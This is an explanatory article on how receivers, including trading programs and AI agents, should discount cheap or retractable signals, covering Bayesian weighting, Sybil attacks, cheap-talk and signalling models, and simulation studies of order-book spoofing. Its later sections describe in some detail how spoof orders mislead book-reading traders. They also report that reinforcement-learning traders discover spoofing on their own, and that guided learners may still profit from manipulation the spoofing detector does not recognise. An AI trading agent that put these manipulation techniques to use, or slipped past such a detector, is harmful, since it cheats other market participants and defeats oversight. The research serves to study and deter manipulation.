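# How AI agents should weigh cheap, retractable signals when forming beliefs

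## What makes a signal cheap, and when a cheap signal still informs

In economics and game theory, a signal is anything one party, the sender, does or states that another party, the receiver, can observe and use to form a belief. Diplomas, prices, product reviews and offers to buy shares are all signals. The receiver may be a person or a program, such as software that trades on an exchange or a language-model agent, in which a large language model reads information, decides and acts. Senders usually know more than receivers and sometimes profit when a receiver believes something false. Economists and biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns the cost of sending a false signal.

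A cheap signal costs its sender almost nothing, whether it is true or false. A retractable signal is one that the sender can withdraw before having to honour it or answer for it. A receiver who believes all such signals, or ignores them all, loses useful information, and basic probability and game theory show how much.

### Three ways to be cheap

In the first of three invented cases, a trader who wants to sell 3,000 shares on a stock exchange begins by placing orders to buy 50,000, priced a little below the market. The order book, the public list of buy and sell orders waiting to trade, now looks crowded with buyers. A trading program treats these orders as evidence that the price is about to rise and bids three cents more per share. The trader sells to the program, makes an extra $90 and cancels the buy orders. They were spoof orders, which a trader places to mislead other traders and intends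 to cancel before they trade.

A kettle maker posts a five-star review of its own kettle in an online shop under a made-up name, and a shopping agent comparing kettles for a customer counts the review in the kettle's favour. One person opens 200 accounts on a website that ranks answers by votes and uses them all to vote for the same answer.

The spoofer relies on cancelling the buy orders before anyone sells into them. The orders are real while they stand, and if they were filled, the trader would be left holding 50,000 unwanted shares. The kettle maker doesn't need to withdraw anything, because a review takes two minutes to write and commits its writer to nothing. The voter relies on casting many votes, since one would hardly move the ranking but 200 might settle it.

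How much a signal costs to send, how easily it can be withdrawn, and how easily its sender can pose as several people can vary separately. A money-back guarantee costs nothing to print, but the shop cannot take it back from a customer who already holds it, while an advertisement costs money but its buyer can pull it the next day. A remedy for one problem may therefore not help with another. Requiring orders to stand for a minimum time would hinder the spoofer but would not stop someone from voting under multiple identities.

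In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur gave the name Sybil attack to the forging of multiple identities by one party. Sybil identities are the many accounts or agents that this party runs and passes off as separate. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers owned by strangers store copies of one another's files or split up a computation. Such a network keeps several copies because some strangers may be faulty or hostile, but the copies give no protection if a single machine is posing as all the strangers who hold them.

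Douceur concluded that unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, a newcomer can practically always present more than one. Two strangers can directly prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A network can therefore set every identity a task, such as a computational puzzle that takes a long time to solve and an instant to check. At best, this limits how many identities a party can present according to its resources, so a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. The network must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can keep solving puzzles one after another, each under a new name. Vouching by existing members has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who already controls five identities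 can admit any number of others.

### What manipulators do to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, fixes how far a signal should move a receiver who knows that some senders cheat. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds are another way of writing a probability. Odds of 1 to 1 are 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 are 80%.

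Suppose honest but sometimes mistaken senders give a signal 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a receiver who starts at even odds should assign the claim a probability of 80% after seeing the signal. Now suppose 30% of senders are manipulators who always send the signal. The signal then appears with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 if the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.86/0.44, or about 1.95, and the receiver should assign the claim a probability of about 66%.

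The discount is the difference between the weight a signal would have if taken at face value and the weight a receiver actually gives it. Statisticians often measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence can be added. On that scale, the manipulators in this example warrant a discount of about half.

Suppose next that some cost deters half of the manipulators, and that they then behave like honest senders. Manipulators are now 15% of the total, the ratio recovers to 0.83/0.32, about 2.6, and the belief rises to 72%. If the deterred manipulators fall silent instead, the ratio is 0.71/0.29, about 2.45, and the belief is 71%. The two cases differ more when no signal is sent. In the first, the remaining manipulators always send the signal, so a missing signal can only come from someone reporting honestly, and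 it lowers the belief from 50% to 20%. In the second, a missing signal may also come from a deterred manipulator, so the belief falls only to 29%.

The first few manipulators lower the ratio the most. A 10% share brings it from 4 down to 2.9, and a 50% share brings it to 1.5. It never drops below 1, because a manipulator who sends the signal regardless of the truth adds only noise, which weakens the evidence without reversing it. But suppose the honest senders stay the same and the manipulators send the signal *only when the claim is false*. If these manipulators make up more than 37.5% of the total, the signal is more common when the claim is false than when it is true, and the receiver should count it against the claim.

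When several signals are independent, their ratios multiply, which is what makes sybil identities attractive. Ten independent votes with a ratio of 1.95 each would justify odds of about 810 to 1. If one person cast all ten based on a single decision, their combined ratio is only 1.95.

More messages from the same sender may not help either. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study a receiver who gets endless messages from a sender whose motives are unknown. Suppose the sender collects private hints about a yes-or-no question, each 75% accurate. An honest sender passes the hints on, so if the answer is yes, about three in four messages will be "yes". A sender who wants the receiver to believe "yes" regardless of the truth can produce the same pattern by sending "yes" at random three times in four. Even after a million messages, the receiver can't tell which kind of sender produced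 the pattern. If the receiver starts with even odds on the question and a 30% chance that the sender is this kind of manipulator, a long run of mostly "yes" messages raises its belief that the answer is yes to about 77%, where it stays.

### Commitment

In the example a cost appeared from nowhere and deterred half of the manipulators. To see where such a cost might come from, it helps to add up everything a manipulator risks. Call the sum the sender's commitment:

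commitment = fee + (chance that someone takes the signal up × loss if so) + (chance of detection × penalty)

The fee is whatever the sender pays just to send. "Taking up" a signal means holding the sender to it, as when another trader sells into a buy order or a customer claims on a guarantee. The last term covers fines, bans, closed accounts and lost reputation. A manipulator's average profit is the gain from misleading the receiver minus this sum, so a manipulator who cares about average profit sends the signal only when the gain exceeds the commitment. (A sender who fears large losses more than averages suggest would need a larger gain.)

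With invented but not absurd figures, the three cases look like this:

| Signal | Fee | Taken up | Detected | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof orders | $0 | 2% × $500 = $10 | 0.1% × $50,000 = $50 | $60 |
| Fake review | $2 | – | 5% × $10 = $0.50 | $2.50 |
| One sybil vote | $0.05 | – | 1% × $0.05 | about $0.05 |

The spoofer stands to gain $90 and risks $60, so the orders are worth placing. All 200 votes together put about $10 at stake. Fast cancellation can reduce both of the spoofer's probabilities, because orders that stand for a second are less likely to trade, and may be harder to investigate, than orders that stand for a minute. If the exchange could raise the chance of a trade from 2% to 10%, the commitment would rise to $100 and this spoof would no longer pay.

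Some burdens on sending a signal fall more heavily on dishonest senders than on honest ones. A fee affects both equally. The loss from a trade falls mainly on the spoofer, since an honest buyer wants the shares, although even an honest buyer can regret an order that can't be withdrawn when news moves the price. Penalties fall mainly on liars if whoever imposes them can tell lies from honest mistakes.

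Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, similarly distinguishes the effort of producing a signal from the penalties that may follow. Some sparrows carry plumage badges that mark them as strong fighters. A false badge may be easy to grow, but on the account Marsili reports, the badges stay reliable because other birds harass or exclude a weak bird whose badge turns out to mislead. Among people, much of the penalty is damage to reputation, and people have found ways to avoid it. A speaker can phrase a bribe so that he can later deny having offered one. Online, a user can repost a falsehood and later disown it, without deleting it, by saying that a repost is not an endorsement. Such deniability makes a signal retractable and, in the terms above, lowers the chance of detection or the penalty while preserving most of the gain.

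Senders' concern for their reputation can both help and hinder communication. When Cheng and Hsiaw let senders care whether receivers think well of them, honest communication became possible in more cases, and one form of deception, in which a hostile sender reports the exact opposite of what it knows, became possible in fewer. But there were also more combinations of senders for which no message conveyed any information.

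### Cheap talk between parties who partly agree

A message can also inform the receiver when nobody can hold the sender to it. Economists call such a message cheap talk if it is also free to send and the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does next.

Cheap talk works easily when the parties want the same thing. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) describes a hunt that succeeds only if every villager joins. Each villager privately knows whether his share of the catch would make the hunt worthwhile, and for some it may not. Without talk, the only stable outcome is that nobody hunts. If each first announces "yes" or "no", those for whom the hunt is worthwhile can truthfully say "yes", and everyone hunts if every answer is "yes". A villager for whom it isn't worthwhile gains nothing by lying. When one party's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worthless, as Wolitzky (2024) notes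 in *Lecture 4* of an MIT graduate course. He adds that an uninformative outcome is always possible, even when the parties want the same thing. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully, and if the sender babbles, the receiver is right to ignore the messages.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard treatment of cases where the sender's and receiver's interests are partly aligned. In the simplest version of its model, the sender knows the state, a number t, while the receiver knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action y. The receiver wants y to match t and loses (y − t)². The sender wants y to be somewhat higher and loses (y − t − b)², where the bias b is a fixed positive number that both of them know. For example,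 a military adviser and a minister may agree that a graver threat calls for more money, but the adviser always favours spending a little more than the minister does.

Full honesty cannot last here. If the minister took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would report t + b, and the minister would soon stop taking it at face value. The adviser can still be honest in a coarser way, by reporting only "low" or "high" according to whether t is below or above some boundary. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the boundary. The minister answers "low" with the midpoint of the lower interval and "high" with the midpoint of the upper one. An adviser whose t is exactly on the boundary must find the two answers equally good; otherwise advisers just to one side of it would want to switch messages. This happens when the boundary plus b is halfway between the two answers, which puts the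 boundary at 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees 0.25 would most like the action 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so "low" is the better message even though he wants to push the action up. At 0.35 his ideal is 0.45, and "high" is better. "High" covers 70% of the range, and this vagueness keeps the sender honest, because if he exaggerates a modestly low state, he gets an action far higher than even he would like. The receiver does much better than with no advice. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, put his expected loss in this example at 0.0308. It would be 1/12, or about 0.083, if he ignored the sender and always chose 1/2.

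More messages are possible when the bias is smaller. The same balancing argument applies at every boundary, and it requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length w, their lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Three distinct messages are possible only if the sender's bias b is below 1/12, so a bias of 0.1 is too large. Two messages require b below 1/4. When b reaches 1/4, the boundary 1/2 − 2b reaches zero and the "low" interval vanishes. Even a sender who sees the lowest possible state then has an ideal action of 1/4, exactly halfway between the 0 that an honest report would bring and the 1/2 that the receiver picks when he has learned nothing. With any larger bias, this sender strictly prefers 1/2, so no sender would admit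 to a low state and "high" would tell the receiver nothing.

Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern is general. Under standard assumptions, a biased sender reveals only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

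The 1/4 threshold depends on the channel. Blume and his co-authors let a random message occasionally replace the one the sender chose, and found that a small amount of noise nearly always improves communication. At b = 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes a three-message arrangement possible, and the receiver's expected loss falls slightly, to 0.0300. Because a low message might be an error, the receiver responds to it with a somewhat higher action. That action is closer to what the sender wanted, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. With noise, some information can get through even for biases between 1/4 and 1/2.

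A receiver can also learn more by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either sale, so he would call either product good, and the buyer learns nothing from hearing it. But he has no reason to lie about which product is better for the buyer. If each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. The result looks fragile, because a seller who earns a little more on one product has a reason to recommend it every time. Wolitzky himself regards the robustness of such outcomes as unclear.

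### When lying costs more than honesty

The kettle maker in the opening example sells one kettle and wants to sell it whether it is good or bad. No partition of messages will help the receiver, so the receiver has to look for signals whose cost depends on whether the kettle is good.

The classic model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other has a productivity of 2. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least a required level of education and 1 to everyone else.

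A less productive worker who meets the education requirement gains 1 in wages, but his cost equals the required level, so he won't meet it if the level is above 1. A more productive worker gains the same 1 at half the cost, so he will meet it if the level is below 2. If the level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, and the employer's belief proves correct. This sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the diploma was.

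Spence also showed that such signalling can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group. Without the signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 but education costs them more than 0.5, so they also end up with less than 1.5. Yet no worker would gain by being the only one to change how much education they get.

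In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea in 1975, called the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of fitness *because* it is a burden. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that biologists should abandon the principle. They re-examined the mathematical models, some of them from the 1990s, and concluded that the cost of cheating is what keeps a signal honest. The cost to honest senders doesn't matter, and in a stable arrangement it may be zero. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested in an experiment with human participants whether honesty depends on a cost to high-quality senders or on a trade-off that differs between high- and low-quality senders, and the results supported the trade-off.

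Spence's numerical example shows how a signal can inform even when it costs honest senders nothing. If education cost the more productive workers nothing and the other group's cost stayed the same, any required level above 1 would still deter the less productive. The sorting would be as sharp as before, without the waste. A buy order on an exchange can come close to this. If someone fills the order, a trader who wants the shares has simply bought them, but a spoofer takes a loss. The lesson for anyone designing a market or a website is to prefer rules that make commitment costly for senders of false signals over fees that every sender pays.

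Számadó and his co-authors caution that senders can keep using signals that aren't honest even on average. The long use of a kind of signal is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable.

### Between full trust and zero weight

In the earlier example, the receiver starts at even odds and 30% of senders manipulate. When the signal arrives, full trust produces a belief of 80% and zero weight leaves it at 50%, while the correct belief is 66%. Each rule's error can be measured as the squared gap between the belief it produces and the correct one, averaged over the times when the signal arrives and when it doesn't. The error is 0.012 for full trust and 0.048 for zero weight. Ignoring the signal is about four times as bad as trusting it fully, largely because the receiver also loses the information in the signal's absence. Zero weight does better only when more than half of senders manipulate.

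That comparison makes full trust look better than it is, because it holds the number of manipulators fixed. In practice, their number depends on how much weight receivers give the signal. Suppose that the spoofer's $90 came from moving the trading program's belief by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%, and that each point is worth $3. Against a commitment of $60, spoofing is profitable only if it moves the belief by more than 20 points. When few traders are spoofing, the program is right to react strongly, which makes spoofing profitable and leads more traders to try it. As their share grows, a program that discounts correctly reacts less, until spoofing only breaks even. With these numbers, that happens when a fifth of senders are manipulators and the right belief after a signal is 70%.

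The weight a signal deserves depends on how much its sender commits. At $90, spoofing is unprofitable even against a program that believes every order, so manipulators stay out and the program is right to trust the signal fully and hold a belief of 80%. At $6, if there are enough would-be manipulators, they keep arriving until they make up seven-eighths of all senders, and the signal should then move the belief by two points. A signal deserves zero weight only when a false one puts nothing at risk and the supply of manipulators never runs out.

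## Spoof orders against traders that learn from the order book

Spoof orders can mislead only traders who draw conclusions from the order book. Many traders do, because the book shows what others say they will pay before they trade. Several research groups have built simulated markets in which some programs learn from the book and others ignore it, and measured how a spoofer affects the earnings of each kind.

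### Orders, quotes and cancellations

A limit order names a quantity and a price. The price is the most a buyer will pay per share, or the least a seller will accept. If an acceptable order is already waiting on the other side, the two trade at once at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order joins the book. The best bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, the best ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders, and the gap between them is the spread. Prices move in small fixed steps, or ticks. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, illustrate spoofing with a book that contains these orders:

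| Side | Price | Shares | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 | |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 | best ask |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 | best bid |
| Buy | 101.00 | 200 | spoof order |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 | |

Anyone selling immediately gets 101.01 for the first three shares and only then reaches the bids for 200 shares at 101.00. The spoofer can watch the bids for those three shares and cancel the spoof order as soon as they start to fill.

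A quick cancellation is weak evidence of spoofing, because honest traders cancel orders constantly, for instance when news changes what a share is worth. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that traders on Nasdaq cancelled 95% of their limit orders, and that the median order lasted less than a second. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order before it trades, which is hard to establish from the orders alone. In one alleged case that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority described in 2013, a trader used large sell orders to push the price down, bought, then used large buy orders to push the price up and sold, all within 0.6 seconds.

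The best-known spoofer is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. US prosecutors charged Sarao with 22 criminal counts in 2015, alleging that before the crash he had used a program to place about $200 million of orders that amounted to a bet on a fall, and had replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing in futures on the S&P 500 share index, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). He received a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed this leniency to his help in identifying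 other market cheats.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined trading on 6 May 2010 and concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they attribute it to the state of the market that day combined with one large, clumsily executed sell order. Researchers cannot rerun that day without Sarao, but in a simulation they can run the same trading day twice, once with a spoofer and once without.

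### The simulated market

Wang and colleagues built a market with a single security, 28 or 65 ordinary traders and 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value fluctuates around a long-run mean of 100,000, and each unit a trader holds at the end is worth the final value. Each trader comes to the market once every 200 steps on average. It receives a noisy reading of the current value, cancels its previous order if it hasn't traded, and places a new order to buy or sell one unit, with equal probability. Traders also have private reasons for wanting more or fewer units, so a trade can leave both sides better off. The sum of the traders' gains, called their surplus, would average about 18,400 with 28 traders and 43,500 with 65 if they coordinated perfectly.

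Some of the traders use a strategy economists call zero intelligence, although they estimate the final value sensibly from their own readings. They then ask for a randomly chosen profit margin. Some versions will accept the best waiting price if it gives them enough of that margin, but none learns anything from the rest of the book, so a spoof order cannot change their estimate of a unit's value or how they price it.

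The other traders use heuristic belief learning. They estimate the value in the same way, but choose their price based on recent orders and trades. For each possible price, they estimate the chance that an order at that price will trade, multiply it by the profit they would make, and pick the price with the highest product.

The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps an order to buy 200 units one tick behind the best bid. This makes demand look much larger, because an average of only 12 orders wait on each side of the book, or 30 in the larger version of the market. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer cancels and reposts before anyone else can act. Ordinary traders trade one unit at a time, so each sale stops at the best bid and never reaches the spoof order. The model also has no fees or fines, so the spoofer risks nothing by posting the order.

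### How a waiting order becomes a false belief

A learning buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price P will trade as

(A + B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of remembered bids at P or less that traded, B is the number of remembered sell orders at P or less, and C is the number of remembered bids at P or more that failed to trade. If a lower bid found a seller, a bid at P would have found one too. A seller who asked for P or less would have accepted P. And if a higher bid failed, a bid at P would have failed as well.

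Suppose the best bid is 100, and a buyer who values a unit at 110 is choosing between bidding 98 and bidding 100. The buyer remembers 6 bids at 98 or less that traded, 4 sell orders at 98 or less, and 5 failed bids at 98 or more. The buyer therefore estimates that a bid of 98 has a 10/15, or 67%, chance of trading. The profit from that trade would be 12, so the expected profit is 8.0. A bid of 100 would make a profit of 10 if it traded. If the corresponding counts give it a 12/16, or 75%, chance of trading, its expected profit is 7.5, so the buyer bids 98.

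Now a spoofer adds 20 failed bids at 99 to the buyer's memory. The chance for a bid of 98 falls from 10/15 to 10/35, or 29%, and its worth falls to 3.4. The bid of 100 is still worth 7.5, because C counts only failed bids at or above the price in question and the spoof order is below 100. The buyer therefore bids 100, even though sellers are no less willing to sell at 98 than before.

The 20 failed bids can accumulate quickly. Each unit of an order that has waited less than 200 steps, the average time between a trader's visits, counts as a fraction of a failure. After 20 steps that fraction is a tenth, so a spoof order for 200 units adds 20 failures. Cancelling the order doesn't erase them, because the formula measures a cancelled order by how long it stood before it was withdrawn.

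The formula wrongly counts untested bids as failures. If a genuine bid at 99 is the highest available and no seller accepts it, that is evidence that sellers want more than 99. But a bid at 99 behind a bid at 100 is untested, because no seller would accept 99 while someone is offering 100. Honest orders further down the book distort the estimate in the same way, but in this market each is for one unit, while a spoof order is for 200.

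A seller's formula mirrors the buyer's. Higher bids make higher asking prices look achievable, so once misled buyers have raised their bids, sellers that learn from the order book may ask for more too.

### What the learning traders lose

Wang and colleagues ran their market in matched pairs. In both runs of a pair, the same traders arrived at the same times with the same private values, and the underlying value followed the same path, but only one run had a spoofer. Any difference between the two therefore came from learning traders reacting to spoof orders. They ran 20,000 pairs for each setting. The table gives averages across the settings, with each group's surplus summed over its members.

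| Effect of spoofing | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Learning traders' surplus | −184 | −238 |
| Other traders' surplus | +19 | +40 |
| Manipulator's profit | 201.8 → 206.1 | 46.3 → 50.5 |

Spoofing raised prices in every setting, and by more in the smaller market, where fewer genuine orders diluted the false ones. Traders who ignored the book gained because they sold to misled buyers at inflated prices. They gained much less than the learning traders lost, so spoofing destroyed surplus as well as transferring it. Ordinary traders' total surplus fell by about 0.9% in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one.

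The manipulator's profits were measured in a separate set of runs, in which a trader bought one unit when it was cheap relative to the long-run mean, waited 1,000 steps and sold it when it was expensive. This is profitable even without spoofing, because the value tends to return to its mean. Placing spoof orders during the wait added about 4 to the profit, a rise of 2% in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one. The increase was statistically significant in every setting, though never large. A manipulator who held more than one unit could have gained more from the same price rise, but selling them might have pushed the price back down.

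How long the false belief lasted depended on how many traders learned from the book. When most did, the gap between the two runs tended to widen over time, as misled traders placed higher orders that later learners took as evidence. The spoof did not change the prices of traders who ignored the book, so when they were the majority, their orders partly corrected the error. The effect also tended to fade towards the end of a run, when traders had more readings of their own and needed the book less.

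### Why some traders keep reading the book

The paired runs hold every trader's strategy fixed, but traders who keep losing to a spoofer might stop learning from the book. Wang and colleagues therefore let traders choose again from seven strategies that ignored the book and four that learned from it, with memories of two to eight trades. The researchers simulated many combinations of these strategies, thousands of times each, and searched for Nash equilibria, mixes of strategies in which no trader could expect to earn more by switching alone. They did this for 18 markets, combining two market sizes with nine environments that differed in how much the underlying value moved (the shocks) and how inaccurate the traders' own readings of it were (the noise). The table shows selected results for the share of traders who learned from the book in equilibrium. Where the search found several equilibria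 for a market, the table lists the share in each.

| Traders | Shocks | Noise | Learning, no spoofer | Learning, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | low | medium | 100% | 91% |
| 28 | medium | medium | 62%, 43%, 0% | 34%, 24%, 0% |
| 28 | high | high | 87% | 97% |
| 65 | low | high | 94% | 80%, 74% |
| 65 | medium | medium | 56%, 56% | 52% |
| 65 | high | medium | 37%, 32% | 0% |

Spoofing usually reduced the share of learners. The one clear exception was the market with 28 traders, high shocks and high noise, where their share rose from 87% to 97%. Learners rarely disappeared. They were present in at least one equilibrium in 16 of the 18 markets without a spoofer, and in 14 with a spoofer. They did best where the traders' own readings were poor, because the order book pools what everyone else has observed. They did worst where large shocks quickly made recent prices obsolete and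 the traders' own readings were fairly good.

Some traders keep learning from the order book despite spoofing, which is evidence against giving it zero weight. In an equilibrium where some traders learn and others don't, both strategies earn about the same, so a learner would gain nothing by ignoring the book. In 12 of the 18 markets with a spoofer, the search found no equilibrium in which everyone ignored the book, because at least one trader could then profit from reading it.

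In many settings, the market as a whole also did better when traders could learn from a spoofed order book than when they could not learn from the book at all. With 28 traders, low shocks and medium noise, the traders' total surplus was 18,189 when they could learn from the book and nobody spoofed. Spoofing reduced it by 149, to 18,040. Removing the learning strategies instead reduced it by 1,275, to 16,914.

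The result did not hold in every market. With 65 traders, low shocks and high noise, surplus was slightly higher when nobody could learn from the book. With medium noise instead, the better of the two equilibria without learners produced about as much surplus as markets with learners did under spoofing. The equilibria are also approximate, because the researchers reduced each market to a game among four or five players and allowed only eleven strategies. Better strategies, whether they used the book or ignored it, might have changed some of the results.

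Even when spoofing is free, giving the order book zero weight is justified only if there is also an endless supply of manipulators. These markets have just one spoofer, and the learning traders' memory also holds completed trades, sell orders and genuine bids. These traders are also as gullible as possible, since they give 200 units from one unknown party the same weight as 200 separate bids. Reading the book still paid in most of these markets, which suggests that a more careful reader could do better. The same team later tested several such readers, along with a change to the exchange's rules.

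### Busy markets and slow spoofers

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, a follow-up by Gu, Wang and colleagues presented in November 2024, dropped the assumption that a spoofer can always cancel in time. Its spoofer returned to the market only once every 50 steps on average, so a seller could sometimes fill the spoof order. Alongside the 200-unit spoof bid, the spoofer placed a real order to sell one unit. The market also had 12 traders who learned from the order book, 12 who ignored it, and a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell.

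The researchers varied liquidity, roughly how easily one can trade without moving the price, by changing where the market maker placed its orders. In the most liquid of nine markets, the orders started close to the estimated value and had small gaps between them, while in the least liquid they started far from it and had wide gaps.

Three spoofers used the same false bid but priced their real sell orders differently. The baseline spoofer always asked for one tick more than the estimated value. The second asked for a fixed margin, tuned for each market. The third was a reinforcement-learning program that learned by trial and error to set the margin from current market conditions. The tuned and learned spoofers earned far more than the baseline, especially where liquidity was low, and did more damage to the learning traders. The baseline spoofer left learning traders better off in most markets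 because it sold to them at low prices. Testing a trading program only against a simple manipulator can therefore make it look safer than it is.

Liquidity protected learning traders, partly because of how the belief formula counts orders. The market maker's sell orders add to the count B, which raises the estimated chance that a low bid will trade. In the earlier example, 20 more sell orders at 98 or less would raise that chance from 10/35 (29%) to 30/55 (55%). The market maker also competed with the spoofer, because its cheaper units sold first when misled buyers raised their bids. The tuned spoofer had to accept a margin of 10 ticks in the most liquid market, compared with 140 in the least liquid.

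Gu and colleagues also compared their spoofer with a slower one that returned about once every 167 steps. The faster spoofer earned between 13% and 35% more, depending on the market, partly because more of the slower one's false bids traded, which cost it money. The faster spoofer also sold more units and adjusted its prices sooner, so the figures overstate the value of quick cancellation alone.

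### Algorithms that find spoofing on their own

The learned spoofer in that study had a built-in false bid. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether a program trained only to make money would discover spoofing on its own. His simulated stock market had ten fast traders who predicted prices from imbalances in the order book, and 1,000 slower ones who relied on their own valuations. He added a reinforcement-learning trader that could buy at the current price, place a bid slightly below it, cancel or renew its bids, sell what it held, or do nothing. Each of these actions is legal. The reward was its trading profit, less a small transaction cost.

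To judge the result, Byrd trained a neural network to score sequences of 20 actions from 0 to 1 for spoofing. The network was almost never wrong on the simulated test data. The unguided learner scored 0.755 on average, close to the 0.842 of Byrd's hand-written spoofing rule. The learner had learned to buy shares, place bids it didn't need, wait for the book-reading traders to push up the price, and sell. A version that could neither cancel nor place waiting bids scored almost zero and earned $405 a day.

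Byrd then used the recogniser during training. In one version, he multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the spoofing score, so a sale that looked entirely like spoofing earned no reward. In the other, he scored each possible next action in advance and made suspicious ones less likely. The table shows average daily profit per trader in dollars. The column for book readers leaves out the fastest of the ten, which Byrd counted separately.

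| Trader under test | Spoofing score | Its profit | Each book reader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Spoofing fixed rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner, reward reduced | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learner, actions re-ranked | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners stayed profitable, at 30–40% of the spoofing traders' earnings, without learning to spoof. The last column gives reason to doubt this, since book readers lost about 50 times as much to the guided learners as to the honest rule, and the guided learners earned about 40 times as much as that rule. The guided learners may have found a milder manipulation, or one that the recogniser had never seen. Byrd notes that such guidance can inhibit only the behaviour it recognises.

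His figures, multiplied out over all the traders, show that the hand-written spoofing rule gained about 3% of what the ten book readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who weren't reading the book. Traders who ignored the book also gained in Wang's simulation. A spoofer's profit can therefore be a poor measure of the harm done.

Byrd's result comes from one simulated market. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) derives general conditions under which an algorithm will learn to manipulate. The algorithm places orders for a market maker. It earns the spread when its limit orders trade and is penalized for holding a large inventory. It can post small or large limit orders on either side, trade immediately at a price already posted, or do nothing. It manipulates when it has shares to sell, posts a large buy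 order, and then places a sell order.

Such a sequence pays because other traders react to the imbalance between the two sides of the book, which the model measures as

(shares at the best bid − shares at the best ask) / (shares at the best bid + shares at the best ask)

The book is buy-heavy when this figure exceeds 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. In Nasdaq data for Apple shares from April 2023, a sell order at the best ask had a 12.9% chance of trading within a second when the book was balanced and a 19.1% chance when it was buy-heavy. A large buy order that turns a balanced book buy-heavy can therefore make a quick sale about one and a half times as likely.

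Cartea and colleagues proved that, under three conditions and for some degrees of aversion to holding inventory, the most profitable strategy includes manipulation, so any algorithm that finds that strategy will manipulate. The conditions are that sell orders trade more readily than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, that the reverse is true when it is sell-heavy, and that a large order reliably tips the book. García Arenas (2025) extended the model in a doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and found that the conditions held for all six large Nasdaq companies examined, including Microsoft and Tesla.

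Unlike the spoofer in Wang's market, this algorithm takes a risk, because its large order stands at the best bid, where anyone can sell to it. An algorithm that is less averse to holding inventory will accept that risk more often. Sometimes it even does better if the large order trades, since it can then resell the shares quickly into the buy-heavy book it created. By García Arenas' definition, this sequence is manipulation but not spoofing, and a rule that tests only for intent to cancel would miss it. A narrower spread makes manipulation less attractive. If the spread were zero, the algorithm could sell immediately at no cost and would gain nothing by tricking others into buying.

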